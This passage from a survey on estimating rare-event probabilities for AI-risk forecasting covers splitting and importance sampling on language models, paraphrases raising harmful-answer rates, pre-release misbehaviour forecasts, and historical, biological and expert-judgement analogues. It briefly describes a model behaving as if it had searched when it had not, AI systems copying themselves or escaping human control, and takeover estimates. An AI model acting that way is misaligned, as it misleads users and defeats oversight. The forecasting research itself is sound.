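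The stages can be set from the results as the simulation runs. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) did this to estimate how often a random prompt makes a model run on for at least 20,000 tokens (word fragments), which wastes a lot of computing. From 1,000 random prompts, they kept the 100 that produced the longest answers, searched for 900 variations that produced answers at least as long, and repeated the process. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a high reasoning setting, the cut-off for keeping a prompt rose from 878 tokens to 1,719 and then 8,118 before reaching the target. The estimated probability was about 3.4 in 10,000, from 3,700 prompts. Plain sampling with the same number of prompts would be expected to find about one case.

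Eshra and colleagues also sampled directly in four set-ups, and their average splitting estimates fell within the 95% intervals from direct sampling. But when they changed how they generated the random prompts, a model's estimate could change by a factor of up to about 100. They present the figures as comparisons between models under fixed conditions and warn against treating them as rates in ordinary use.

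Splitting seems safer than importance sampling when the modeller knows little about the route to the rare outcome. *Fluctuations of Rare Event Simulation with Monte Carlo Splitting* (2022) suggests that importance sampling is generally less robust. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found some support for this in small language models, using events with probabilities from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. For the rarest events, importance sampling often found no triggering input and returned an estimate of zero. Their splitting method, which searches the model's internal activations instead of its text inputs, reduced this problem.

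The best method also depended on how Parulekar and Liu penalised errors. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, splitting often beat its strongest rival, a method that tends to overestimate. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, the rival could do better. Someone deciding whether to release a dangerous system might reasonably prefer the method that tends to overestimate, but a forecaster who wants an unbiased estimate should not.

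### Extrapolating from less extreme cases

Even if no simulated run ends in disaster, many may be near misses of varying severity. Extreme-value theory describes the shapes that the far end of a distribution tends to take, so a modeller can fit a curve to the worst cases and extend it to estimate how likely worse ones are.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, did this for behaviours that might appear only after a company releases a model to the public. For each query they measured p, the probability that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour, such as instructions for making a dangerous chemical. They then gave the query a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Among the highest scores, the theory suggests a straight line:

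log S(ψ) = aψ + b.

Jones and colleagues fitted the line's parameters, a and b, to the ten highest scores in a small test. To predict the worst query among n, they extended the line to the score that only one query in n should exceed. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their misuse tests of the worst query, the method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

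A factor of ten is a wide margin, but such an estimate is useful when testing has produced no examples of the outcome. The forecasts went at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test set, and the test queries came from the same source as the later ones. Jones and colleagues had mostly used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence as a stand-in for the probability of harmful answers in general. In 2026, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, which made it practical to estimate the general probability itself. From estimates for 30% of 7,725 reworded requests, they predicted the worst-case risk in the other 70% fairly well.

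Rewording had a large effect on the chance of a harmful answer. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the model Phi-4 had roughly a one in a million chance of answering harmfully. The most harmful of 25 ordinary paraphrases raised that chance to 19%. Testers whose test set lacked such paraphrases would see little sign of this risk.

Extrapolating from small AI accidents to large ones and then to extinction, the natural approach for the AI transition, assumes that the largest disasters are bigger versions of the small ones. That may be true of wars and earthquakes, but an AI takeover probably requires abilities that today's accidents don't involve, such as resisting a coordinated attempt to shut the system down. A curve fitted to accidents without those abilities can't be used to predict when they will arrive, so the extrapolation could underestimate the risk. It could also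 overestimate the risk, because governments might respond to a large accident with controls that make a larger one less likely.

### Record rainfall in simulated winters

Weather researchers have used large ensembles of simulations to estimate the chance of events that nobody had yet observed, and they could check much of their work. In January 2014, south-east England had 30% more rain than in any previous January for over a century. The Thames flooded, and the clean-up cost more than £1 billion. Thompson, Dunstone and colleagues (2017), in *High risk of unprecedented UK rainfall in the current climate*, asked whether anyone could have anticipated it.

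The researchers used the Met Office's climate model to simulate the winters of 1980 to 2015 many times. Each simulation started from the observed state of the atmosphere, oceans and sea ice in a particular May or November. They ran 40 versions from each starting date, and the weather in these versions gradually diverged. This produced 22,400 simulated months between October and March, or about 3,700 winters' worth, compared with 210 observed months.

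The simulations showed a 7% chance that, in any given winter, at least one month in south-east England would beat the observed record for that month. The chance of a record in at least one of the four regions of England that the study could cover was 34%. The chance of a month as wet as January 2014 was just over 1% a year. The Met Office used the method to estimate the likelihood of record rainfall for the government's National Flood Resilience Review, according to the Met Office's *High risk of unprecedented rainfall*.

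Before trusting these figures, Thompson and colleagues tested the model against observed weather. They drew thousands of short series from the simulations, each as long as the observed record, and calculated the mean, standard deviation, skewness (how lopsided the distribution is) and kurtosis (how heavy its tails are) of each. A region passed if each of the four observed values fell within the range that contained 95% of the corresponding simulated values. South-east England and three other regions passed. Two western regions failed, and the researchers left them out.

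They also compared the simulations with a rainfall record going back to 1880 and got 6% instead of 7%. Counting the simulated records directly and fitting an extreme-value curve gave similar answers. The large ensemble greatly narrowed the uncertainty. With only 35 years of data, they could not rule out a 1% annual chance of a month with at least 234 mm of rain. Only two months in the full ensemble were that wet, which puts the chance at about 0.05%.

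Thompson and colleagues say that counting is unreliable for events rarer than about 0.1% a year, and that relying on a single climate model may make the results overconfident. They also treat the climate as unchanging from 1980 to 2015, which would be wrong over longer periods. In a set of 100-year simulations, *Variability conceals emerging trend in 100yr projections* finds that climate change increases the number of records for average UK winter rainfall by 70%. The four statistics mostly describe ordinary months, so a model could pass on all of them and still be wrong about the wettest month in a thousand years.

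An AI modeller can't do most of this. The transition has no completed cases, so there is no observed average or spread to compare with the simulated one, and no older record to use as a second check. Thompson and colleagues could exclude the two western regions because rain gauges had shown that the model was unreliable there. If a simulation of the transition is unreliable about, for example, how governments react to a serious warning, modellers won't have comparable data to find the problem in time. The weather model also uses physical laws that stay the same in a record winter, while the rules of politics and business may change during the transition.

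Ord and colleagues suggest testing a risk model on smaller and more common disasters as a partial substitute. If a simulation sometimes ends with AI systems permanently escaping human control, it should also produce many brief escapes and near misses, which researchers can count in the real world. A poor match between the simulated and real counts would be good evidence against the model, while a good match would be reassuring about the early steps but leave the last ones untested.

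### Forecasts checked after a model's release

Forecasts of a language model's behaviour can be checked against real use, a kind of check that the transition lacks. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, July 2026) reports how well OpenAI could forecast a new model's misbehaviour. The researchers took real conversations with an older model, removed the last reply and had the new model write a replacement. They used the share of bad replies as the forecast, then measured the same behaviours in real use after the release.

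For GPT-5.4, the researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour and fixed their forecasts before looking at the real rates. Across GPT-5.4 and earlier models, forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rate. That is good for rates this low, but on average the GPT-5.4 forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. They did, however, beat that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

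The least accurate forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 and observed 35.2, about 21 times as many. They traced most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as tools that behaved differently.

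Sampling error limits the method too. Williams and colleagues expected to detect a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred at a rate of about 0.003% or higher, the rule-of-three limit for 100,000 conversations. A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. They propose sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for it afterwards, as in importance sampling, but point out that this wouldn't help if the failure depends on a new ability that old conversations never require.

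A modeller could use such rates as inputs to a simulation of the transition, for example to set how often an AI system deceives its user. The modeller would still need another source for how companies and governments respond to the deception.

### The limit set by model error

With importance sampling or splitting, a modeller can measure a one-in-a-million risk in a simulation quite precisely. The probability in the world may be far higher, because the simulation may be wrong. Ord and colleagues' formula, introduced earlier, weights the risk if the model is right and the risk if it is wrong by how likely each case is, and adds them. Suppose the model gives a risk of one in a million, there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong, and the risk in that case is 1%. The total is then

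0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000101,

or about one in ten thousand, which is 100 times the modelled risk.

Neither term can be negative, so the total is at least as large as the second term, the chance that the model is wrong times the risk if it is. In the example, this minimum is one in ten thousand, however safe the simulation looks. Even if the modeller ran the simulation 100 million times and found the modelled risk to be zero, the total would fall by only about 1%. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a physicist who put the probability that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰. A number that small adds almost nothing to the total, so nearly all the remaining risk comes from the chance that the physics behind it is wrong.

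A 1% chance that a model is wrong is not a pessimistic assumption. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got the scrutiny that leading journals get, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also distinguish three kinds of error: the theory may be inadequate, the model may apply a good theory badly, or the calculation may contain a mistake. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test knew the theory but left one reaction out of their model. They expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15.

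An argument with more steps is more likely to contain a mistake. A safety analysis for an earlier collider used about 30 steps of reasoning to put the yearly chance of creating a dangerous form of matter below two in a billion. Ord and colleagues calculate that if each step has a one in ten thousand chance of being mistaken, the argument has a 0.3% chance of failing somewhere. After the collider had been running for five years, two researchers found that the analysis had taken the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, even though people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived.

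One objection is that a flaw in the argument could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower. Ord and colleagues accept this for ordinary estimates. But when the estimate is one in a million, almost any other answer is higher. If a simulation puts the risk from AI at 10% or 30%, accounting for model error could move the estimate either way.

The weakest part of the calculation is the risk if the model is wrong, because the model can't be used to estimate it. If the forecaster lowers that risk from 1% to 0.1%, the total drops from about 101 in a million to about 11 in a million. For very small risks, the final estimate therefore depends mostly on the forecaster's guess about what the model leaves out.

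A second model can lower the floor if it fails for different reasons. Two independent models that each have a 1% chance of being wrong have a one in ten thousand chance of both being wrong. If the risk in that case is still 1%, the floor falls to one in a million. Real models of the AI transition are unlikely to be that independent, because their builders read the same forecasts and often use the same estimates of computing growth. And if language models play the decision-makers in both and rarely make extreme choices, both will miss the same disasters.

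## Real repetitions in laboratories, social experiments and history

Researchers who repeat a real process don't have to model it, so they avoid the errors a model would introduce. Nobody can repeat the transition, but biologists and social scientists have repeated other processes in which small accidents might have large effects. History also contains a few partial repetitions, such as the separate beginnings of farming.

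### Replaying evolution in bacteria

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single clone. His laboratory kept them under identical conditions and moved a hundredth of each population to fresh liquid every day. Every 500 generations the researchers froze a sample, which they could later revive. The liquid contains a little glucose, which the bacteria eat, and about twelve times as many molecules of citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use when oxygen is present.

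For more than 30,000 generations, no population evolved the ability to use the citrate. By generation 31,500, some cells in one population could use it, and that population later grew to several times its former size. The other eleven populations still couldn't use it after 65,000 generations.

One success in twelve populations is a frequency of 8%, with a 95% interval from about 0.2% to 38%. The count also doesn't show why that population succeeded. It may have had an extremely rare mutation that could have happened in any of the twelve at any time, or earlier mutations may have been needed first, so that only a population with the right history could make the change.

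Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008) tested this in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation* by reviving frozen cells from 16 points in the successful population's past, always choosing cells that couldn't use citrate, and letting them evolve again. Restarts from every generation should succeed equally often if the cause was a rare mutation, but later starting points should succeed more often if history mattered.

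In the first of three experiments, 72 populations evolved for about 3,700 generations under the original conditions. In the other two, the researchers spread very large numbers of cells on plates with citrate as the food source and waited 59 days in one experiment and 45 days in the other.

| Starting generation | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestor to 15,000 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 40 | 0 of 800 |
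| 20,000 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 | 2 of 200 |
| 25,000 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 200 |
| 27,000 to 27,500 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 | 2 of 200 |
| 28,000 to 30,000 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 60 | 0 of 600 |
| 30,500 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 30 | not run |
| 31,000 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 | 1 of 200 |
| 31,500 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 30 | 1 of 200 |
| 32,000 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 30 | 2 of 200 |
| 32,500 | 2 of 6 | 1 of 30 | 0 of 200 |
| All | 4 of 72 | 5 of 340 | 8 of 2,800 |

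All 17 successes came from generation 20,000 or later. To test whether this was luck, Blount and colleagues randomly reassigned the successes to starting points a million times. The random successes came from generations as late as the real ones in 0.9% of the shuffles for the first experiment, 0.07% for the second and 8% for the third. Together, the three results would be very unlikely if the starting generation made no difference.

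The researchers also tested 8.4 trillion ancestral cells and found no citrate users. By the rule of three, the ancestor's rate of producing them was below about 3.6 per 10 trillion cells per generation. For a set of later cells that had already succeeded in a replay, they estimated a rate of 6.6 per 10 trillion. The population's history had therefore at least roughly doubled the chance of the change, and probably raised it much more. The change was still unlikely, since only 6 of 236 replays succeeded even from generation 32,000.

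This case falls between the equal-risk and doomed-or-safe ensembles described earlier. The populations' histories gave them different chances, but luck still decided most of what happened within each history. All 216 replays from the original ancestor failed, although a population descended from that ancestor eventually succeeded. The replays lasted at most 3,700 generations, while the preparation seems to have taken about 20,000. Simulations of the AI transition can likewise miss an outcome that needs a long build-up if the runs are too short.

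Later work explained some of the delay. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) found that using citrate would have been slightly useful to the ancestor. But early in the experiment, mutations that greatly improved growth on glucose kept spreading through the population, and rare citrate users couldn't compete. Those glucose mutations then made citrate use harmful. After further mutations it became slightly useful again, and by then the competition had eased enough for weak citrate users to survive and improve.

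### What other replays have found

Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018), in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, surveyed 51 laboratory studies covering 17 species. Thirty-five started identical populations in identical conditions, as Lenski did. Fourteen first gave populations different histories, then moved them to a shared environment, and five restarted populations from earlier points. Some studies used more than one design. The reviewers picked the studies for variety, so the survey doesn't measure how often evolution repeats itself.

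Usually only the broad outcomes recurred. All twelve of Lenski's populations evolved faster growth and larger cells, often through mutations in the same genes, but the exact mutations were rarely the same. In one study, researchers took a clone from each population after 2,000 generations on glucose and grew its descendants on another sugar, maltose. At first the clones differed greatly in how well they grew on maltose, but most of these differences had disappeared after 1,000 generations. However, populations that perform equally well in their usual conditions often perform very differently in new ones.

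Some replays did split sharply, as when five populations of algae that evolved with extra carbon dioxide adapted in two very different ways. In another of Lenski's populations, an early lineage eventually drove a fitter rival extinct. When researchers restarted the contest, the same lineage tended to win because it was better placed to gain large improvements later. Blount and colleagues conclude that populations with similar histories tend to evolve alike, and that selection makes populations converge less reliably the longer they have been apart.

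The outcome depends on the environment as well as the history. Another laboratory got *E. coli* to use citrate by applying prolonged and intense selection for that one ability. A frequency from Lenski's experiment therefore applies only to its conditions, and a small change in the rules could turn a rare outcome into a common one.

The probability a forecaster estimates depends on how specifically the outcome is described. "Some company builds transformative AI" is broad and, like faster growth, might happen in nearly every rerun. "People permanently lose control of it" could be rare, like citrate use. Experiments on bacteria can't show whether it is, since natural selection has no close equivalent in the decisions of governments and companies.

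### Parallel worlds for songs and opinions

People copy one another, which gives early accidents another way to grow. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, tested this with 14,341 people, most of them recruited through a website for teenagers. Participants could listen to 48 unknown songs by unknown bands, rate them and download any they liked. Some saw only the names of the songs and bands. The rest were divided among eight separate "worlds" in each of two experiments, and also saw how many earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world.

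The downloads of participants who chose independently served as a measure of each song's quality. Popular songs took a larger share of the downloads in all eight social worlds than among these independent listeners, and a song's share also varied more from world to world. Both effects grew in the second experiment, when the researchers listed songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them over a grid. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the others could finish almost anywhere. Watts later gave the example of "Lockdown", which ranked 26th for quality but came first in one social world and 40th in another.

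Even complete knowledge of the songs and the listeners would not have let the researchers predict the winner, because the worlds began the same and drew on the same kinds of people. But the rankings in those worlds may not have had time to settle. Van de Rijt, in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, reanalysed earlier experiments in which participants first saw misleading information that favoured inferior options, and found that the better options gained ground in every one. In a new experiment that ran for longer, the better option eventually became the most popular in every trial. On this evidence, copying may change the temporary leader more often than the eventual winner.

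Macy, Deri and colleagues applied the same design to politics in *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization* (2019). They recruited 4,581 American Democrats and Republicans for two experiments of ten worlds each, and asked them whether they agreed with 20 statements on unfamiliar subjects, such as banning cryptocurrencies. In each experiment, participants in eight of the worlds could see which party had so far been more likely to agree with a statement, while those in the other two could not.

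In the first experiment, among people who identified strongly with a party, the average gap between the parties was 10 percentage points without this information and 29 points with it. On 13 of the 20 statements, Democrats were more favourable in some worlds and Republicans in others. Between any two of the eight social worlds, the parties swapped sides on a statement 49% of the time, about as often as expected by chance. The views of the first ten people to answer predicted later party positions much better (a correlation of 0.67) than the parties' independent leanings did (0.18).

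The second experiment offered a $100 prize for predicting which party would agree more, and asked people to think about the reasons. Participants copied less, and the parties' independent leanings predicted the outcome better (a correlation of 0.69) than the first ten people did (0.42). For the same issues and the same kinds of people, outcomes therefore depended much less on early accidents when participants paid more attention to content.

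Macy and colleagues found no sign that their worlds were converging over time, but this was partly a result of how they designed the experiment. They told participants which party was ahead but not by how much, so a few people departing from their party's position couldn't gradually shift what the next person saw. The researchers argue that this is more realistic, since most people know which party backs a policy without knowing the exact figures. They also chose statements on which people had few fixed opinions, where copying should be strongest.

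A new AI policy might be open to the same kind of accident when no party has taken a side, so a modeller has some reason to let early political positions vary by chance between runs. However, the experiments provide little evidence about rare outcomes because they had only eight worlds. An outcome with a 31% chance in each world would still have a 5% chance of appearing in none of them.

### Farming, writing and states

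The best historical repetitions come from societies that had little or no contact. Archaeologists generally accept that people began farming independently in at least the Fertile Crescent, China, New Guinea, Mexico, South America and eastern North America. All of them did so within roughly the last 12,000 years, although modern humans have existed for around 300,000. Such close timing suggests a shared cause, and a common proposal is the warmer, steadier climate that followed the last ice age.

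Writing appeared independently in Mesopotamia, China and Mesoamerica, and perhaps in Egypt, where people may have taken the idea from Mesopotamia. The first states arose in those regions and also in the Indus Valley and the Andes. The Americas are an especially useful case because their peoples had been separated from those of Europe and Asia for more than 10,000 years, and they too developed cities, kings, taxes and monumental buildings.

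The details varied widely. Mesopotamian scribes first wrote mainly to keep accounts, while the oldest large body of Chinese writing records questions put to ancestors and gods. The Inca ran an empire of millions without writing in the usual sense, keeping records on knotted cords. Mesoamericans put wheels on small figurines but built no carts, perhaps because they had no large animals to pull them. States also appeared there some 3,000 years later than in Mesopotamia, and that delay mattered greatly when the two hemispheres met.

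A list of the independent origins of farming and states doesn't show that either was inevitable, because it includes only the successes. Some peoples with suitable land kept foraging until outsiders arrived. To estimate a probability from the list, a historian would have to decide how many separate societies had the opportunity and for how long, and there is no agreed way to count them.

Simultaneous inventions raise the same problem. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office on 14 February 1876. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, and asked whether inventions are inevitable. If several people are close to the same invention, removing one of them shouldn't delay it much.

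The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton pointed out in 1979 that luck could produce such a list. Suppose many people attempt each possible invention, each person has a small chance of success, and on average one person succeeds per invention. The number of successes then follows a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for rare independent events. About 18% of the inventions would have exactly two inventors and 8% would have three or more. But 37% would have none, so they would not appear on any list. Simonton found that the recorded numbers of double, triple and larger coincidences fit this pattern well. Frequent coincidences are therefore compatible with many possible inventions failing to arrive on time.

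### Why was England first?

The Industrial Revolution began only once, unlike farming, which began independently several times. In *Industrial Revolution in England and France* (1977), the economic historian Nicholas Crafts argued that a single case can't show why England was first. If the key inventions in cotton spinning depended partly on luck, France might have had the better chance in the early eighteenth century and still have lost. Historians who know that England was first can always find ways it differed from France, but they can't rerun the century to see which differences mattered.

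One win is weak evidence of how likely that win was. If a historian thinks England's chance of going first was equally likely to have been 80% or 40%, England's win moves the odds only from even to two to one in favor of 80%.

The economist Walt Rostow replied to Crafts in 1978 under the title *No Random Walk*. In 1994 the historian David Landes also rejected the appeal to accident, and argued that so large a change must have had deep causes. Part of the case against Crafts is that the Industrial Revolution involved several draws, since British firms led in cotton, iron, coal and steam power. If two countries had equal chances at each of ten independent breakthroughs, a given country would win eight or more only about 5% of the time. But the breakthroughs weren't independent, because better iron made better steam engines and steam engines drained coal mines. France also had important inventions,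 including the Jacquard loom and a method of making soda from salt.

Another reply is to test a proposed mechanism instead of counting outcomes. Robert Allen, also an economic historian, argued that British wages were high and coal was cheap, so machines that replaced workers with fuel were worth developing in Britain but not in France. Historians can check this against wage and price records without a second Industrial Revolution. Some who did concluded that British wages, especially those of the women who spun yarn by hand, were too low to support Allen's argument.

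Neither side has clearly won this dispute, but the replies don't refute Crafts's basic point. Evidence about wages and coal can show that England had an advantage, but not how often a country with that advantage would have industrialised first. Later industrialisations weren't independent repetitions, because Belgium, Germany and Japan could copy British machines. Economists who fit random growth models to world economic history also have only one history to fit. A second country that develops transformative AI would probably also be copying the first, or at least reacting to it.

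### Borrowing other events as repetitions

Without repetitions of the transition, some forecasters count events that resemble it in some way. They then face the reference class problem, since each resemblance gives a different frequency. Freitas-Groff's very wide range of starting probabilities for extinction came from several such comparisons. Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, gives these figures for four of them, measured over fifty years where the risk builds up with time:

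| Comparison | What it measures | Range | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a much more capable species | Share of other species driven extinct | 0 to 67% | 6.7% |
| Other proposed threats to humanity, such as asteroids | Chance of human extinction | 0 to 0.056% | 0.005% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | Chance of human extinction | 0.6% to 6.3% | 3.9% |
| AI systems so far | Chance of killing 8 billion people | 0 to 0.1% | 0.07% |

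The figure for inventions may look odd, because no invention has ever caused human extinction. Freitas-Groff started from a prior, a probability distribution chosen before looking at the record, and updated it on the number of threatening inventions that people had survived. With the prior used here, called Beta(0.5, 0.5), the estimated chance of extinction from the next invention after n harmless ones is

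0.5 / (n + 1).

Seven harmless inventions give 6.25% and 81 give 0.61%, close to the two ends of the range. The answer therefore depends largely on how many past inventions the forecaster calls threatening. It also depends on the prior. An equally common prior, which treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, gives 1/(n + 2) after n harmless inventions, or 11% after seven.

For takeover, Freitas-Groff estimated that AI would come to control 5% to 60% of humanity's present resources, with averages of about 16% to 26%. These figures are much higher than those for extinction, mainly because of two comparisons. Governments and companies control a weighted average of 20% of resources across the measures Freitas-Groff used, and simple extrapolations of automation give AI about 30% of the economy. The comparison with newly capable species gives only 6%. These figures can't replace a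 probability of permanently losing control, because losing resources to AI isn't the same thing.

In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt combined Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour, and found 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade. That implies about a 2% chance of such an event each year. Because the count is so small, the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 4%. Poor records add more uncertainty. The rate appears to jump in the 1500s and again in the 1900s, probably in part because more people were writing things down.

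Among these events, frequency was roughly inversely proportional to the death rate, so disasters that killed 10% of the population were about a tenth as common, at 0.2% a year. This gives a 5% chance of such a disaster within 25 years. Steinhardt added another 10% for AI, a personal judgement informed by the history. New technologies had not directly caused any of the disasters on the list, which suggests less risk from AI. But many of the worst disasters, and many extinctions of other species, came from things that copy themselves or from groups that coordinate to gain resources, and AI systems may be able to do both.

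Steinhardt also asked whether years are the right unit. World economic output has doubled about as many times since 1900 as it did between the year 0 and 1900. If disasters come at a steady rate per doubling, there should be many more per decade now than in the past. Steinhardt didn't think the data fit this, but the question matters for AI because a fast transition could include several doublings in a few years.

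### Histories that leave no observers

Extending Steinhardt's pattern to events that kill everyone would give a rate of 0.02% a year. Over 300,000 years, the expected number of extinctions would be 60, and the chance of avoiding them all would be about one in 10²⁶. So the pattern presumably stops holding before it reaches extinction. A possible objection to this inference is that nobody could have observed anything except survival.

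*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) develops the objection with a simple model. Suppose that a huge asteroid hits half of all habitable planets, and that only 10% of the planets it hits later have intelligent observers, while all the others do. Of 200 planets, 100 escape and 100 are hit, of which 10 have observers. Those on 10 of the 110 inhabited planets, or 9%, find a great impact in their past. If they took 9% as the true frequency, they would be too low by a factor of 5.5. In general, if P is the chance of the disaster and Q is the chance that observers exist afterwards, the true frequency exceeds the observed one by a factor of

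(1 − P + PQ) / Q,

which grows without limit as Q approaches zero. The deadlier the disaster, the less the survivors' records reveal about it.

Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom named this effect in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010). They argued that it makes people underestimate the risk of disasters that could have prevented humans from existing, such as very large impacts and volcanic eruptions. It should have much less effect on Steinhardt's figures for disasters that killed 1% or 10% of the population, since plenty of people survived to record them.

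The philosopher Teruji Thomas rejects the argument in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). For a single planet, the probability of escaping the asteroid and having observers is 1 − P, the same as the probability of escaping. The probability of being hit and still having observers is P × Q. Q doesn't affect the comparison between a high value of P and a low one, because it multiplies both by the same amount. So observers who find no impact should lower their estimate of P just as much as an astronomer watching safely from elsewhere would. The 9% figure omits the evidence that their planet produced observers at all, which was less likely if impacts were common.

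An example from the philosopher John Leslie supports this. Fifty marksmen in a firing squad all miss their prisoner. The prisoner could not have observed any other outcome, but would still be right to suspect that they missed on purpose. The argument is harder to make if the universe is so large that observers exist somewhere whatever the risk. The existence of some observers is then no evidence about P, and some theories of how to reason about one's own existence imply that the shadow exists after all.

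Some estimates of natural risks rely less on our own survival. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* uses the age of the Earth. If cosmic disasters often destroyed planets, most observers should live on planets that formed early, before a disaster had time to strike. The Earth formed fairly late, which suggests that such disasters happen less than once in a billion years. The method covers only disasters unrelated to human activity, so it can't put an upper bound on the risk from AI.

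The dispute matters most for the record of earlier inventions. If an invention had caused human extinction, nobody would be left to list it, so the count of extinctions had to be zero. If Thomas is right, the zero is still good evidence and a forecaster can use Freitas-Groff's calculation unchanged. A forecaster who gave survival no weight would be left with the average of the prior, 50%.

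## Expert judgements of how history could have gone

The easiest way to rerun an event is to ask an expert to imagine it going differently. A historian can consider whether the First World War would have happened if Archduke Franz Ferdinand had survived his visit to Sarajevo, and a forecaster can imagine the next ten years of AI in the same way. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock (2015) presented counterfactual history as the missing control group in policy debates. Anyone who says a policy worked implies that things would have gone worse without it, but nobody has observed what would have happened.

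Experts' judgements of how history could have gone depend on their theories, so those judgements may be poor evidence for the theories. Tetlock began measuring this problem in the 1990s.

### Near misses and favourite theories

A close-call counterfactual is a claim that history nearly took a different course. In *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief-System Defenses* (1998), Tetlock asked professional observers of world politics to judge such claims. He also scored the observers on a composite measure of their need for closure and simplicity. High scorers like definite answers and simple explanations, and dislike ambiguity.

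The first of two studies used near misses that threatened general theories about world politics. One is that states join forces to stop any state that threatens to dominate the others. This theory looks weaker if Germany came close to winning either world war. Another is that nuclear weapons make leaders too cautious to fight a major war, which is hard to believe if the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 nearly started one. Experts tended to reject near misses that undermined a theory they favoured, and high scorers did so most. Tetlock named this the "I was not almost wrong" defence.

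Experts can reject a near miss in several ways. They can deny that the small event could have gone differently, or deny that it would have changed the outcome. They can also accept both points but argue that history would soon have returned to its course. For example, someone who thinks the First World War was inevitable can accept that the Archduke might have lived, but still think another crisis would have started the war a year or two later.

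In the second study, which was about failed forecasts, experts welcomed near misses because an outcome that almost happened made the forecast look almost right. Someone who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to stay in power could argue that the coup of August 1991, which collapsed within three days, would have succeeded if the plotters had been better organised. Here too, high scorers used this defence most.

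Either response can be reasonable. An expert with good evidence for a theory should be slower to believe in near misses that contradict it, and some failed forecasts really were almost right. But the combination suggests bias, because experts with the same style of thinking accepted that history could easily have gone differently when this excused their failed forecasts and doubted it when this contradicted their theories.

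In a 1999 article, *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics*, Tetlock found that political views had a similar effect. Conservative experts were more likely than liberal ones to reject the claim that the Soviet Union would have become milder if the party had removed Stalin early. Tetlock also asked experts to imagine that researchers had found evidence on such questions in the Kremlin archives. The experts were more critical of the imaginary researchers' methods when the findings contradicted their views.

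The same thing could easily happen with AI. Suppose engineers shut down an AI system that has begun copying itself to outside computers. Someone who trusts current safety measures can say the measures worked, while someone who expects disaster can say the engineers were lucky. If each person then uses the incident to set the risk in an imagined rerun, their reruns will mostly reflect what the two of them already believed.

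### An outcome and its alternatives

In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001), Tetlock and the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow studied whether experts' judgements about alternative histories are consistent with each other. In two of their experiments, they asked experts to trace how the probability of an outcome had changed over time.

The first was about the Cuban missile crisis, which they treated as lasting from 16 to 29 October 1962. By the last day some kind of peaceful ending was certain, so its probability was 1. Experts worked backwards from there and drew a curve of how likely a peaceful ending had been on each earlier day. They also drew a curve for all the more violent endings, which had a probability of 0 by the last day. A peaceful ending and a more violent one are the only possibilities, so on any given day

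P(peaceful ending) + P(more violent ending) = 1.

When experts judged the violent endings as a single group, the two curves added up to only slightly more than 1. Other experts judged the same endings in six narrower groups, which separated, for example, local fighting from fighting that spread, and conventional war from nuclear war. The probabilities of these six groups added up to much more than the probability of the single group, and adding the probability of peace brought the total well above 1.

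The second experiment covered a much longer period. Experts judged when the West's geopolitical dominance of the world had become inevitable, and how likely the alternatives had been in earlier centuries. These alternatives included another civilisation becoming dominant, or none doing so. As in the first experiment, the probabilities added up to slightly more than 1 when the alternatives were judged as one group, and to well over 1 when they were split into six narrower groups.

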